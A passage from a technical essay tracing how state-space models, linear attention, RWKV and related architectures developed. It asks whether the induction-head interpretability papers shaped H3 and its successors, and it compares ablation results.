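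But the layer required too much computation for general use. The entries of its convolution filter are $K_j = CA^jB$, so computing them requires multiplying by the $N \times N$ matrix $A$ once for every position. For a sequence of length $L$, this takes about $N^2L$ operations, or roughly a billion for a state of 256 numbers and a sequence of 16,384 steps.

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, by Gu, Goel and Ré, removed this obstacle in November 2021 with a model called S4. If $A$ were diagonal, its powers would simply be powers of the $N$ numbers on the diagonal. A change of coordinates does make the HiPPO matrix diagonal, but the new coordinates contain numbers as large as $2^{4N/3}$. For a state of 64 numbers, that is more than $10^{25}$, far beyond what ordinary computer arithmetic can handle accurately.

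They got round this by splitting the matrix in two. The original matrix's entry in row $n$ and column $k$ is $-\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)}$ below the diagonal, $-(n+1)$ on the diagonal and zero above it. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)}$ to every entry makes each diagonal entry $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and each entry below the diagonal the negative of its mirror image above. A computer can diagonalize a matrix of this kind without producing huge numbers. The added matrix is also simple because it has rank one, which means that each entry is a factor for its row times a factor for its column.

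Powers of such a combination are still slow to compute, so Gu and colleagues avoided them. They computed the Fourier transform of the filter first, which means evaluating a sum at the $L$ points $z$ where $z^L = 1$. At these points a geometric series replaces all the powers with one inverse (leaving aside the conversion from continuous time to separate steps):

$$\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} CA^jB\,z^j = C\,(I-A^L)(I-zA)^{-1}B$$

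The Woodbury identity, a standard formula in linear algebra, then gives the inverse of a diagonal matrix with a rank-one correction, using little more computation than inverting the diagonal matrix alone. A final inverse Fourier transform recovers the filter. In theory, the work now grows almost in proportion to $N+L$. The published software used a simpler method, whose work grows with $N$ times $L$, because it runs well on graphics processors. In the largest layer of one benchmark, the time for a training step fell from 141 milliseconds to 5, and memory use fell from about 13 gigabytes to 34 megabytes.

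The tools in this derivation all come from approximation theory, control theory or numerical linear algebra, and the derivation requires no knowledge of what happens inside a transformer.

S4 handled long-range dependencies that earlier models could not. In Path-X, the hardest task of a benchmark called the Long Range Arena, a model receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels as a sequence of 16,384 values and has to determine whether a path connects two markers. All previous models had done no better than guessing, while S4 got 88% right. Gu and colleagues also tested S4 on language. They replaced the attention layers of a strong transformer with S4 and trained the resulting model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It reached a perplexity of 20.95, against 20.51 for the transformer and 23.3 for the best earlier model without attention in their comparison, and it generated text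 60 times as fast as the transformer.

In this literature, "long range" meant carrying information across thousands of steps. An induction head also has to select one item by its content, which a convolution like S4's can't do on its own. S4 solved the long-range problem but not content-based selection, and its good score on WikiText-103 made that gap easy to overlook.

### The 2022 models

Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, found in March 2022 that most of S4's machinery was unnecessary. They dropped the rank-one correction and kept only the diagonal part, which reduces the filter to a weighted sum of powers:

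$$K_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\lambda_n^{\,j}$$

Gupta and colleagues' model, DSS, averaged 81.9% on the Long Range Arena, compared with 80.2% in their own run of S4. DSS still needed starting values from the HiPPO matrix, because it failed on Path-X with random ones. They tested it only on classification and left language modelling to future work. In June 2022 Gu, Gupta, Goel and Ré introduced S4D, another diagonal version of S4. H3's long-term memory takes its starting values from S4D.

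The first model in this line that aimed only at language was Gated State Spaces (GSS), also from June 2022. Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces*, two of the four at Google, had found that S4 and DSS trained more slowly than expected on Google's own chips, because the Fourier transforms took so long. They therefore fed the state-space layer only 256 numbers per token instead of 1,024, and made up for the loss by multiplying its output with a second, much wider projection of the input:

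$$O = \Big(\mathrm{DSS}\big(\phi(XW_1)\big)\,W_3 \odot \phi(XW_2)\Big)\,W_4$$

Here $X$ is the input, $\phi$ is a standard nonlinear function, and the $W$s are learned matrices. This design made training two to three times as fast as with DSS. On separate short sentences, GSS reached a perplexity of 13.3, slightly better than a transformer's 13.5. On whole books, a larger version came close to the best of several strong transformer variants, 11.3 against 11.2, with about the same computation.

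Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *MEGA*, took a different approach in September 2022 and kept attention. They put an exponential moving average in front of it, which they describe as a simplified state-space model:

$$x'_t = \alpha \odot x_t + (1-\alpha\odot\delta)\odot x'_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha=\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\delta=1$, the averaged vector $x'_t$ is half the current token, a quarter of the previous one, an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The tests covered text, translation, images and speech. On WikiText-103, Mega reached a perplexity of 18.1, against 18.7 for a transformer and 20.95 for S4. The basic version's computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but a second version cuts the text into blocks of fixed length, which makes the growth linear.

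Mega computes queries and keys from a moving average of the input but values from the original input, which closely resembles Anthropic's smeared keys. Each key therefore contains part of the preceding token, while the value contains only the current token, which is roughly what an induction head needs from the layer below it. The queries also contain earlier tokens, so the match is less exact. Ma and colleagues give a different reason for the averaging, which is that attention has no built-in preference for nearby tokens and moving averages are a classic way to add one.

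The references in these papers fit this history. HiPPO, the linear state-space layer and S4 came too early to cite either induction-head paper. A later revision of the S4 paper, which refers to work from June 2022, cites neither, and Gupta and colleagues don't either. Mehta and colleagues don't cite them in their main text, and Ma and colleagues don't cite them where they motivate and describe Mega's design. Missing citations can't rule out influence on the papers that came after March 2022, but their authors give other reasons for their choices, such as speed and a preference for nearby tokens, and those reasons are enough to explain the designs.

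### What seemed to be wrong with language in mid-2022

By the summer of 2022, several groups knew that state-space models did worse than transformers on language, but they had not agreed on why. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that S4 trails transformers on WikiText-103 and say that transformers dominate where the data are "inherently discrete", like words rather than sound waves. They suggest combining S4 with other kinds of model so that their strengths complement each other.

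Mehta and colleagues worried mainly about speed. They also thought that attention might be better at short-range interactions, so they built a hybrid model in which every fourth layer was a transformer layer. This improved the larger model's perplexity on books from 11.3 to 10.5. The attention layers processed separate blocks of 512 tokens and couldn't retrieve anything from earlier blocks. Researchers who believed that the models mainly lacked exact long-distance recall wouldn't have designed the hybrid this way. Attention may still have helped partly through recall, since names and phrases often recur within 512 tokens, but Mehta and colleagues didn't test for that.

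The S4 and DSS papers found it crucial to use HiPPO starting values, but Mehta and colleagues got equally good results from random ones on large language datasets. Better memory matrices were therefore unlikely to close the gap on language.

Fu and colleagues begin the H3 paper by asking whether attention has abilities that state-space models lack, or whether transformers have simply benefited from years of tuning and from chips built to run them. To address the second possibility, they developed FlashConv, a faster way to compute long convolutions on graphics processors, alongside the recall tests and the new layer. FlashConv doubled the speed of earlier S4 models on the Long Range Arena, and they call it critical for training models with billions of parameters. It draws on their lab's earlier work on fast attention and is unrelated to induction heads.

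H3's developers, who had read Olsson and colleagues closely, were the first in this line of work to describe the problem as a failure to look up a particular token by its content. This gives some independent support to the conclusion, drawn from their citations, that the induction-head papers helped diagnose the problem more than they supplied a component.

### Where the recall tests came from

Recall tests are much older than the diagnosis. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used tasks with long delays to show what their long short-term memory (LSTM) network could remember. Later researchers made copying tasks a standard test for recurrent networks. In these tasks, a network receives a short string and must reproduce it after many irrelevant steps. Mamba's selective copying task is a variant.

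Associative recall tests go back at least to 2014, when Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory. In one of their tests, the network read a list of items, saw one of them again and had to produce the item that had followed it in the list. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described seven years later, apply the same rule to tokens instead of whole items. In 2016 Ba and colleagues gave a network a series of letter-digit pairs followed by one of the letters, and the network had to return the matching digit. H3's associative recall test has the same format.

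The developers of S4 and its successors therefore had suitable tests available from the start, but they mostly used others that rewarded summarising a long signal well. Olsson and colleagues connected match-and-copy behaviour to how well large transformers use their context, which made an old test for small recurrent networks relevant to language models.

### Short convolutions before the smeared keys

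In 2016 James Bradbury and colleagues introduced quasi-recurrent networks, which replace most of the slow step-by-step computation in an LSTM with convolutions over the last few tokens. If the convolution covers two tokens, the candidate for storage is

$$z_t = \tanh\!\big(W^1 x_{t-1} + W^2 x_t\big)$$

so it combines each token with its predecessor. The gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ come from similar convolutions. In the fullest version, the network then computes

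$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot c_t$$

These equations can implement the recall procedure that H3 uses in its simplest case. Suppose $i_t$ is close to one when the previous token was the key a, $f_t$ stays close to one, and $o_t$ is close to one when the current token is a. The network then stores the token that followed a and outputs it when a appears again. Bradbury and colleagues wanted faster recurrent networks and did not present their model as a recall circuit, but a language model had every operation needed for one key six years before H3.

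A closer precedent for Hyena is Primer, which David So and colleagues at Google published in September 2021, three months before the first induction-head paper. They used an automated search that made many random changes to a transformer's program and kept the variants that learned language best for a given amount of computation. One of the two most useful changes was passing queries, keys and values through a convolution over three tokens. Hyena has short convolutions in the same place, whereas Anthropic's smeared keys changed only the keys. Both Primer and Anthropic's experiment kept ordinary attention, but Primer's convolutions had worked in larger language models.

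The search did not explain why the convolutions helped. The induction circuit suggests they helped because they let a single layer do what would otherwise take two. But researchers could adopt the convolutions without any explanation. Primer's other main change, a different activation function, spread this way. Ma and colleagues discuss it in the Mega paper because it made training faster, then replace it with a more stable alternative.

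### Gates

Gating is the oldest of H3's ingredients. LSTM networks have used gates since 1997 to control what enters and leaves their memory. Yann Dauphin and colleagues brought gates to convolutional language models with the gated linear unit, in work they presented in 2017. It multiplies one projection of the input by another that a sigmoid function $\sigma$ has squeezed to between 0 and 1:

$$(XW+b)\odot\sigma(XV+c)$$

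Noam Shazeer showed in 2020 that gated linear units improve transformers. Mehta and colleagues cite his work, along with a gated attention layer by Hua and colleagues from early 2022, as their reason for gating a state-space model in GSS. The last multiplication in H3 is nearly the same operation as the gate in GSS, but H3 also has the shift and another multiplication before the long-term memory. Fu and colleagues took H3's multiplications from linear attention, so the two groups arrived at this gate within six months from different starting points.

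Gates also appear in the theory of state-space models. In the October 2021 paper on the linear state-space layer, Gu and colleagues take the simplest such model, $\dot{x} = -x + u$, and compute it in steps of length $\Delta$ by a standard method (backward Euler):

$$x_t = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}\,x_{t-1} + \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}\,u_t$$

If the step length is $\Delta = e^{z}$, this becomes

$$x_t = \big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,x_{t-1} + \sigma(z)\,u_t$$

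which is the gate of a recurrent network. A long step overwrites the state with new input, and a short one preserves it. Mamba's selection relies on the same relation, because it lets the current token determine the step length. Gu, Mamba's first author, had therefore published the mathematical basis of selection two months before Elhage and colleagues' paper, although he didn't publish a language model that used it in this way until December 2023.

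| Ingredient | Early source | Date | Did interpretability lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates that control a memory | LSTM | 1997 | No, the aim was to remember across long delays |
| Associative recall test | Neural Turing Machine | 2014 | No, it tested an external memory |
| Recall test with letters and digits | Ba and colleagues | 2016 | No, it tested rapidly changing weights |
| Short convolution in a gated recurrent network | Quasi-recurrent networks | 2016 | No, the aim was speed |
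| Gated convolution for language | Gated linear units | 2017 | No |
| Short convolution on queries, keys and values | Primer | September 2021 | No, an automated search found it |
| Efficient long-term memory | Gu and colleagues | November 2021 | No, it came from numerical mathematics |
| Match-and-copy as an explanation of in-context learning | Olsson and colleagues | March 2022 | Yes |
| Gated state-space layer for language | Mehta and colleagues | June 2022 | No, the aim was faster training |

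### Would someone have combined them soon?

The age of the ingredients doesn't show that H3 was imminent. Quasi-recurrent networks combined short convolutions, gates and a recurrent memory in 2016, but never became a serious rival to attention. The S4 paper reports a perplexity of 33.0 on WikiText-103 for a language model of this type, against 20.95 for S4. That model was smaller and several years older, so the design accounts for only part of the difference. But the comparison shows that how the components are arranged, and how well the memory works over long distances, matters at least as much as having the components.

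The long delay since 2016 is also not good evidence that the combination was hard to find, because the complete set of parts had not been available for long. An efficient memory for very long sequences arrived only with S4 in November 2021, and the simpler diagonal versions followed between March and June 2022. H3 appeared about 14 months after S4 and six months after S4D and GSS.

Researchers at Stanford, Tel Aviv University, IBM, Google, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California contributed to the models of 2022, and each model appeared within a few months of the last. Two of these teams had turned to language modelling by September. With so many people working on the problem, progress seems unlikely to have taken several years longer without the induction-head papers.

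A shorter delay is quite plausible. Mehta and colleagues had a gated state-space layer, a focus on language and Google's computers, yet their layer failed H3's induction task almost completely. Adding a shift would have been easy, but they measured perplexity and speed, which didn't reveal that recall was the problem. But they believed the model needed help with short-range interactions, and that could have led them to a short convolution, the form of help that takes the least computation. Similar reasoning led Ma and colleagues to Mega's moving average. A group could therefore have added the shift for a different reason, although that reason would not have led them to multiply keys and values before storing them.

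The size of the delay also depends on whether attention layers are allowed. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same 50 billion tokens of web text. Without attention, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 and GSS 24.0, while a transformer reached 20.6. With two attention layers each, H3 reached 19.6 and GSS 19.8, so both beat the transformer. At this size, GSS, which its developers had designed for speed, was already good enough for a hybrid model in June 2022. The recall diagnosis made a large difference only to models without attention.

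## Linear attention and revived recurrent networks as independent routes

While some researchers developed state-space models to replace attention, others worked on linear attention and recurrent networks, mostly in different labs and for different reasons. If one of these other groups achieved good recall, or built language models as good as transformers, without the induction-head papers, something like H3 would probably have appeared without those papers too. But only independent work can show this, and anyone who designed a model after H3 came out in December 2022 may have picked up Anthropic's ideas second-hand.

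### Linear attention

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, wanted to get rid of attention's quadratic cost. Their method depends on the order of multiplication. Without the softmax, attention multiplies three matrices (apart from a normalising factor), and it doesn't matter which pair comes first:

$$\big(\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^\top\big)V = \phi(Q)\,\big(\phi(K)^\top V\big)$$

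The left side needs a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which is 100 million entries for 10,000 tokens. The right side needs only a table of key dimensions by value dimensions, or 4,096 entries if both have 64. In a language model, where each token may only use earlier ones, this small table becomes the running sum $S_t$ from the introduction. A second running sum, of the keys alone, keeps the weights adding up to one:

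$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad r_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

The layer is therefore a recurrent network with the state $(S_t, z_t)$. To reproduce softmax attention exactly, $\phi$ would need infinitely many dimensions, so Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple function that keeps every component positive.

"Transformers are RNNs" tested its linear attention layer on copying short strings, on images and on speech, but not on written language. The layer matched ordinary attention at copying strings of up to 128 symbols. It generated small colour images more than 4,000 times as fast as a transformer, although that transformer didn't cache its keys and values, which would have made it faster. On speech, the layer got 8.1% of phonemes wrong, against 5.1% for ordinary attention. None of these tests showed whether the layer could find one particular item among many.

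### A memory that can correct itself

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) appeared in February 2021, ten months before the first induction-head paper. It showed that linear attention is, apart from normalisation, a design that Schmidhuber had published in 1991. In a fast weight programmer, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights reads the input and updates the weights of a "fast" network as it goes. In linear attention, the matrix $S_t$ holds these fast weights, and each new token adds an association between a key and a value.

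They found two weaknesses by treating the matrix as a memory. It can hold only as many separate associations as its keys have dimensions, and it cannot change an association once it is stored. Suppose the key a is the vector $(1,0)$, the key b is $(0,1)$, and the values are single numbers. A text assigns 2 to a and 5 to b, and later assigns 7 to a. With plain addition, a query for a then returns 9 instead of 7. Normalising as Katharopoulos and colleagues do gives 4.5, the average of the old and new values.

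Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with the delta rule, which engineers had used since 1960 to correct errors in simple networks. The model looks up what the memory currently returns for the key and stores only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

The model computes $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. It determines how much of the old value to replace.

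| Step | Memory after addition | Memory after the delta rule, with $\beta_t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Write 2 under a | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Write 5 under b | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Write 7 under a | (9, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Query a | 9 | 7 |

At the last write, the memory returns 2 for a, so the delta rule adds $7-2=5$. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ it would add 2.5, leaving the value halfway between old and new. The rule doesn't make the memory larger. If a new key overlaps with old ones, writing under it still changes the values the memory returns for them.

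They checked both weaknesses with recall tests. In the first, a model read between 20 and 600 key-value pairs and then had to return the value for one of the keys. Linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 pairs, as the theory predicts, while softmax attention had trouble only above 500 pairs. In the second, the model read 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys, so many keys received a new value, and it had to return the latest one. The additive update failed, and the delta rule did better than every other update they tried.

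These are associative recall tests, almost two years before H3. But each key arrived in the same step as its value. In real text they are separate tokens, so a model has to connect each token to the one before it. The previous-token head does this in Anthropic's circuit, and the shift does it in H3. Schlag and colleagues had worked out how to store and correct associations, but their tests could not reveal that a layer might fail to form them between separate tokens.

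They also trained language models on WikiText-103. With 40 million parameters, the transformer reached a perplexity of 34.1, linear attention 38.3, and linear attention with the delta rule, which they called the Delta Network, 35.5. With 90 million parameters, the figures were 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5, so the larger Delta Network's perplexity was about 6% above the transformer's. In the H3 paper's comparison of models without attention, GSS's perplexity was about 17% above the transformer's and H3's about 2%. The data and context lengths differ, but a rough comparison puts the Delta Network of early 2021 between GSS and H3.

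*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* continued the same research programme by extending the Delta Network in June 2021, before either Anthropic paper. The programme also shares some of its origins with H3. H3's developers took their associative recall test from Ba and colleagues, who had designed it in 2016 for a network with fast weights. Researchers in the neighbouring field therefore already had the idea that an efficient sequence model should be judged as a key-value memory, and they reached it through the theory of memory, without analysing a trained transformer.

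### RWKV and the date of its token shift

RWKV is mostly the work of Bo Peng, who publishes his code under the name BlinkDL and released models long before he wrote a paper. RWKV mixes each token with its predecessor before computing anything else, a step he calls token shift. Hyena's developers later compared this to Anthropic's smeared keys, so it matters which technique came first.

SourceForge (2021), a site that keeps copies of software releases, lists RWKV version 0.01, dated 13 August 2021, as the "first release with RWKV, MHA_rotary, MHA_pro, and time-shift mixing". That is a month before Primer, four months before Elhage and colleagues' paper, and almost seven months before Olsson and colleagues reported the smeared-key experiment. The next release, dated 25 August, adds "MHA_shift". MHA stands for multi-head attention, so this was probably ordinary attention with shifted tokens,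 which is close to what Anthropic later tried.

Token shift may be older still. In RWKV's README, Peng says he took it from his earlier project, minGPT-tuned, which was last changed on 9 August 2021 according to Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. RWKV's project wiki dates his discovery to 2020, but this is weak evidence, because Peng warns in a later README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that the wiki's history is "AI-written" and might contain errors. Even August 2021 is before Anthropic published its induction-head research.

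Peng argues that the vector at each position has two jobs, predicting the next token and collecting context for later positions, and that the shifted part can specialise in the second. His reasons for the shift don't involve looking up earlier tokens. When he tried it in ordinary attention, he found that the values used it heavily and the queries less. An induction head needs the previous token in its keys and the current one in its values, so someone who had the induction circuit in mind would have looked at the keys first. Peng doesn't mention the keys. *KV shifting attention enhances language modeling*, a much later paper, does derive its design from induction heads. It starts from the fact that they need at least two layers of attention, and proves that shifting keys and values reduces the depth and width a model needs.

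The August 2021 trick also differed slightly from Anthropic's smeared key. In Peng's description of the first version, half of a vector's components come from the current token and half from the previous one. Later versions, which may have come after March 2022, use learned proportions, which make the formula match Anthropic's. The first version is still enough for recall because it lets the key at one position depend on the previous token.

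The rest of the layer comes from Apple's Attention Free Transformer of May 2021. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, give the mature form. Leaving out a separate weight for the current token, it is

$$o_t = \sigma(r_t)\odot\frac{\sum_{i\le t} e^{-(t-i)w+k_i}\odot v_i}{\sum_{i\le t} e^{-(t-i)w+k_i}}$$

The vector $w$ determines how fast the weight on past tokens decays in each component. Both sums can be computed recurrently, because each is multiplied by $e^{-w}$ when a new token arrives. The result is a weighted average of past values, and the gate $\sigma(r_t)$ controls how much of it passes through.

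This has the same layout as H3 in its simplest case, with a shifted key, a long memory and a final gate. Suppose one component of $k_i$ is 8 whenever the previous token was $a$, and 0 otherwise. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, the value that followed $a$ still makes up about 97% of that component's average after 100 other tokens, if the component doesn't decay. If the gate opens only when the current token is $a$, the layer recalls that value. A pair that occurs twice doubles the output in H3, but not in RWKV, because RWKV takes an average.

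The August 2021 version already had the gate, the keys and values, learned weights based on how far back a token lies, and the shift. It was not yet a recurrent network. Those weights could take any form instead of decaying steadily, so the model had to go back over all earlier inputs for every new token. Peng called his next version the first to run as a recurrence. Still, he had arranged the main parts of an H3-like layer before Anthropic published anything on induction heads, and without a recall test to guide him. This is probably the best piece of evidence that the arrangement didn't depend on Anthropic's work. It doesn't show that anyone would have recognised the arrangement's significance, and few people outside the project seem to have taken much notice of it at the time.

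Peng may also have found the recall problem independently. He writes that small transformers have difficulty copying tokens such as people's names from earlier in a text. His remedy, Head-QK, compares the final vector at the current position with those at all earlier positions and directly raises or lowers the scores of the tokens found there. This builds the copying half of an induction head into the model's output. According to the wiki, other researchers discovered the importance of this mechanism only years later, but the release notes from August 2021 don't mention Head-QK, so it can't be used to show that Peng was first. He left it out of his large models to keep them purely recurrent.

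Peng and colleagues did not publish a paper until May 2023. They gave efficiency as their motive, cited neither Anthropic paper, mentioned H3 and Hyena only as related work, and named quasi-recurrent networks as the most similar earlier design. They trained models with 169 million to 14 billion parameters on 330 billion tokens. On average across twelve standard language tasks, these models did about as well as transformers of similar size and with similar amounts of training.

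Most ordinary benchmarks use short texts that require little memory, so a model could match transformers on them without good exact recall. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that RWKV may do badly when it has to recall small details from a very long context, because all the information has to pass through a few vectors. RWKV was also sensitive to the order of the prompt. On one task, reordering the information raised its score from 44.2% to 74.8%. Putting the question first helps because a recurrent model has to select what to keep as it reads.

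### Models that came after H3

Several well-known models from 2023 and 2024 look at first like further independent cases. RetNet came from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, the Linear Recurrent Unit and Griffin from Google DeepMind, and xLSTM from a group around Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM.

| Model | Date | Stated aim | Recall or induction test | Reported result against a transformer of equal size |
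|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Recurrent Unit | March 2023 | Explain why state-space models work by rebuilding one from a plain recurrent network | None | No language test |
| RetNet | July 2023 | Parallel training, cheap generation and good quality together | None among its main tests | Lower perplexity above about 2 billion parameters |
| Griffin | February 2024 | Efficient training and fast generation on long texts | Mamba's induction and selective copying tasks, and looking up numbers in a phone book | Slightly better, but a third of its layers use local attention |
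| xLSTM | May 2024 | See how far an LSTM can get at the scale of modern language models | An associative recall test with many queries | Lower perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Combine rapid forgetting with precise corrections | Several retrieval tests | Lower perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters |

The models' own developers reported these results, and they have an interest in a favorable comparison. RetNet's results didn't hold up well, since other groups later found that it performed worse than a well-tuned transformer at 1.3 billion parameters.

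The Linear Recurrent Unit paper set out to explain the success of S4, and its authors included Albert Gu, who had led the work on S4 and advised on H3. Griffin builds on the Linear Recurrent Unit and adds a convolution over four tokens, which its developers credit to H3's shift SSM. So if the induction-head papers influenced that shift, they also influenced Griffin. xLSTM also passes its queries and keys through a short convolution, and its developers describe part of its block as similar to those in state-space models. These three models therefore aren't evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic's work.

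RetNet is harder to classify as independent. It keeps the matrix memory of linear attention, multiplies it by a fixed number slightly below one at every step so that old entries fade, and has no shift. This design doesn't depend on H3, but RetNet's developers compared it with H3 and Hyena, so they knew that work and were competing with it.

Still, the mathematics behind most of these models is older. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, describes RetNet, Mamba-2, xLSTM's matrix memory and Gated DeltaNet as fast weight programmers that update their memory in different ways. They differ mostly in how they forget. RetNet's decay rate is fixed, whereas Mamba-2 and xLSTM compute theirs from the current token. Researchers could have found these variants by adding the gates that LSTMs had long used to the model in Schlag and colleagues' paper.

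### How the delta rule came back

Gated DeltaNet, which has since reached released models, has one parent on each side of the dividing line. It comes from Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, and combines Schlag and colleagues' delta rule with the gate from Mamba-2, Dao and Gu's successor to Mamba from May 2024:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^\top$$

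With $\alpha_t = 1$ this is the delta rule. Dropping the term $\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ instead leaves a rule like Mamba-2's, which shrinks the whole memory and adds the new value. Suppose the memory holds $(7, 5)$, as in the earlier example, and the text then changes topic and assigns 4 to a, with $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and $\beta_t = 1$. The delta rule alone gives $(4, 5)$, which is right for a but keeps the outdated value for b. Mamba-2's rule gives $(4.7, 0.5)$, which nearly clears b but leaves some of the old value in a. The combined rule gives $(4, 0.5)$, which is right for a and nearly clears b.

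The delta rule took more than three years to get from small experiments to models with over a billion parameters, mainly because it ran slowly on graphics processors. Each correction depends on what the memory returns at that moment, so the early software processed tokens one at a time. In June 2024, Yang and other colleagues found a way to process whole blocks of tokens at once. As with S4, the breakthrough came from numerical linear algebra, in this case a standard technique for multiplying many matrices of the form $I-\beta kk^\top$.

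This history suggests that diagnosing the recall problem shouldn't get too much credit. Schlag and colleagues identified the problem of limited memory and proposed a good remedy in February 2021, and Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to care about recall a year later, but the Delta Network still had to wait for a faster algorithm. However, the interest in recall that followed H3 gave Yang and colleagues a good reason to return to the delta rule. Without that interest, they might have started later.

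### Could the idea have spread without citations?

The strongest objection to treating any of this work as independent is that researchers pick up ideas in conversation and on social media, and don't always remember or cite the source. This could have happened with RWKV. Peng took part in the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group, and several EleutherAI members became co-authors of the RWKV paper. EleutherAI had made GPT-Neo, one of the public models in which Tom Lieberum found probable induction heads for Olsson and colleagues' paper. Someone in that community could easily have heard in 2022 that copying from context matters and that mixing neighbouring tokens helps, without reading Anthropic's papers.

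Induction-head research could have influenced any of the work after March 2022, including the learned version of token shift and the choices Peng made as he scaled up. The missing citations don't rule this out.

The case for Anthropic's influence is much less convincing for work from before December 2021. Its ideas could then have spread only through private conversations, because the company had not yet published anything about induction heads. This is very unlikely for Schlag and colleagues, since they explain in detail how they derived their diagnosis from a much older theory of memory. Peng's stated reason for the shift differs from the one Anthropic's work would have suggested. A common cause is more plausible than a leak. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 how much language models can learn from their context, and the amount of computation attention requires was a problem for everyone.

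The early work can't show how fast these lines would have advanced afterwards. Before December 2021, the best-documented independent model was the Delta Network, which had 90 million parameters and performed clearly worse than the transformer. RWKV was then a small personal project, but the sample code in its README loads a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose file name is dated 3 September 2022, almost four months before the H3 paper. If Peng built that model without help from the induction-head papers, a language model without attention that was competitive on ordinary benchmarks would have existed by late 2022 anyway. If the papers did help him, they most likely affected only details, since the layout of the layer dates from August 2021.

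## Ablation experiments: how much the recall-inspired parts improved language models

Even if the induction-head papers led to some components being developed sooner, the effect on AI capabilities depends on how much those components improved language models. Researchers can measure this by removing or replacing one component and retraining the model. The improvement varies widely between components and also depends on whether the model contains any attention.

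### H3 with and without attention

For H3, the main evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who compared 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters, all trained on the same 50 billion tokens.

| Layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (GSS) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer, with attention in all 12 layers, reached 20.6. GSS was 3.4 points worse, and H3 closed 3.0 points of that gap, or 88%. This fits the diagnosis that older state-space models lacked recall, since H3 was designed to pass two recall tests that GSS failed.

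With two attention layers in each model, however, H3's advantage over GSS fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. Attention improved GSS by 4.2 points and H3 by only 1.4, presumably because it gave GSS the recall that H3 already had. H3 gave the correct next token 14% more probability than GSS (on a geometric average) when neither had attention, and 1% more when both had it.

At the end of 2022, a developer had two ways to improve on GSS. Switching to H3 gave a perplexity of 21.0. Keeping GSS and adding two attention layers gave 19.8, which was better than both H3 alone and the transformer. The hybrid still needs quadratic computation in two layers, but its key-value cache is only a sixth as large as that of a transformer with attention in all 12. If H3's layer had appeared a year later, hybrids built in the meantime would have had perplexities about 0.2 points higher, and models without attention would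 have had perplexities 3.0 points higher.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026), which Albert Gu and Tri Dao supervised, predicts that developers will use linear layers mostly in hybrids, because a fixed-size state limits what a model can retrieve. If that prediction is right, the smaller figure is the relevant one.

The 0.2-point difference could be due to chance, though, because Fu and colleagues give only one result for each model. It could also grow or vanish in a larger model. Allen-Zhu (2026) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and that some of them became measurable with ten times as many tokens. H3's comparison used a tenth as many parameters and half of the 100 billion tokens. The 3.0-point difference is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

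Two hybrids with equal perplexity may also differ on long documents, because perplexity averages over all tokens and a model can predict most of them without looking up anything far back. Both hybrids had two attention layers, so the comparison can't show whether H3 with one would have matched GSS with two, which would halve the cache. It also can't show which part of H3 accounts for the gap between the models without attention, because H3 and GSS differ in several ways.

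Fu and colleagues also trained H3 hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of the Pile, a larger text collection. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. This is encouraging for hybrids in general, but it doesn't show what H3's layer contributed, because there was no GSS hybrid of that size for comparison. GPT-Neo was also not a strong baseline. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compared public models on common-sense and reading tasks, where the largest H3 hybrid averaged 58.0%, GPT-Neo 56.5% and Pythia, a newer transformer of similar size, 59.1%.

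### What FlashConv contributed

FlashConv speeds up the standard way of computing a long convolution. With the fast Fourier transform (FFT), the convolution of an input $u$ with a filter $f$ is

$$y = \mathrm{FFT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{FFT}(u)\odot\mathrm{FFT}(f)\big)$$

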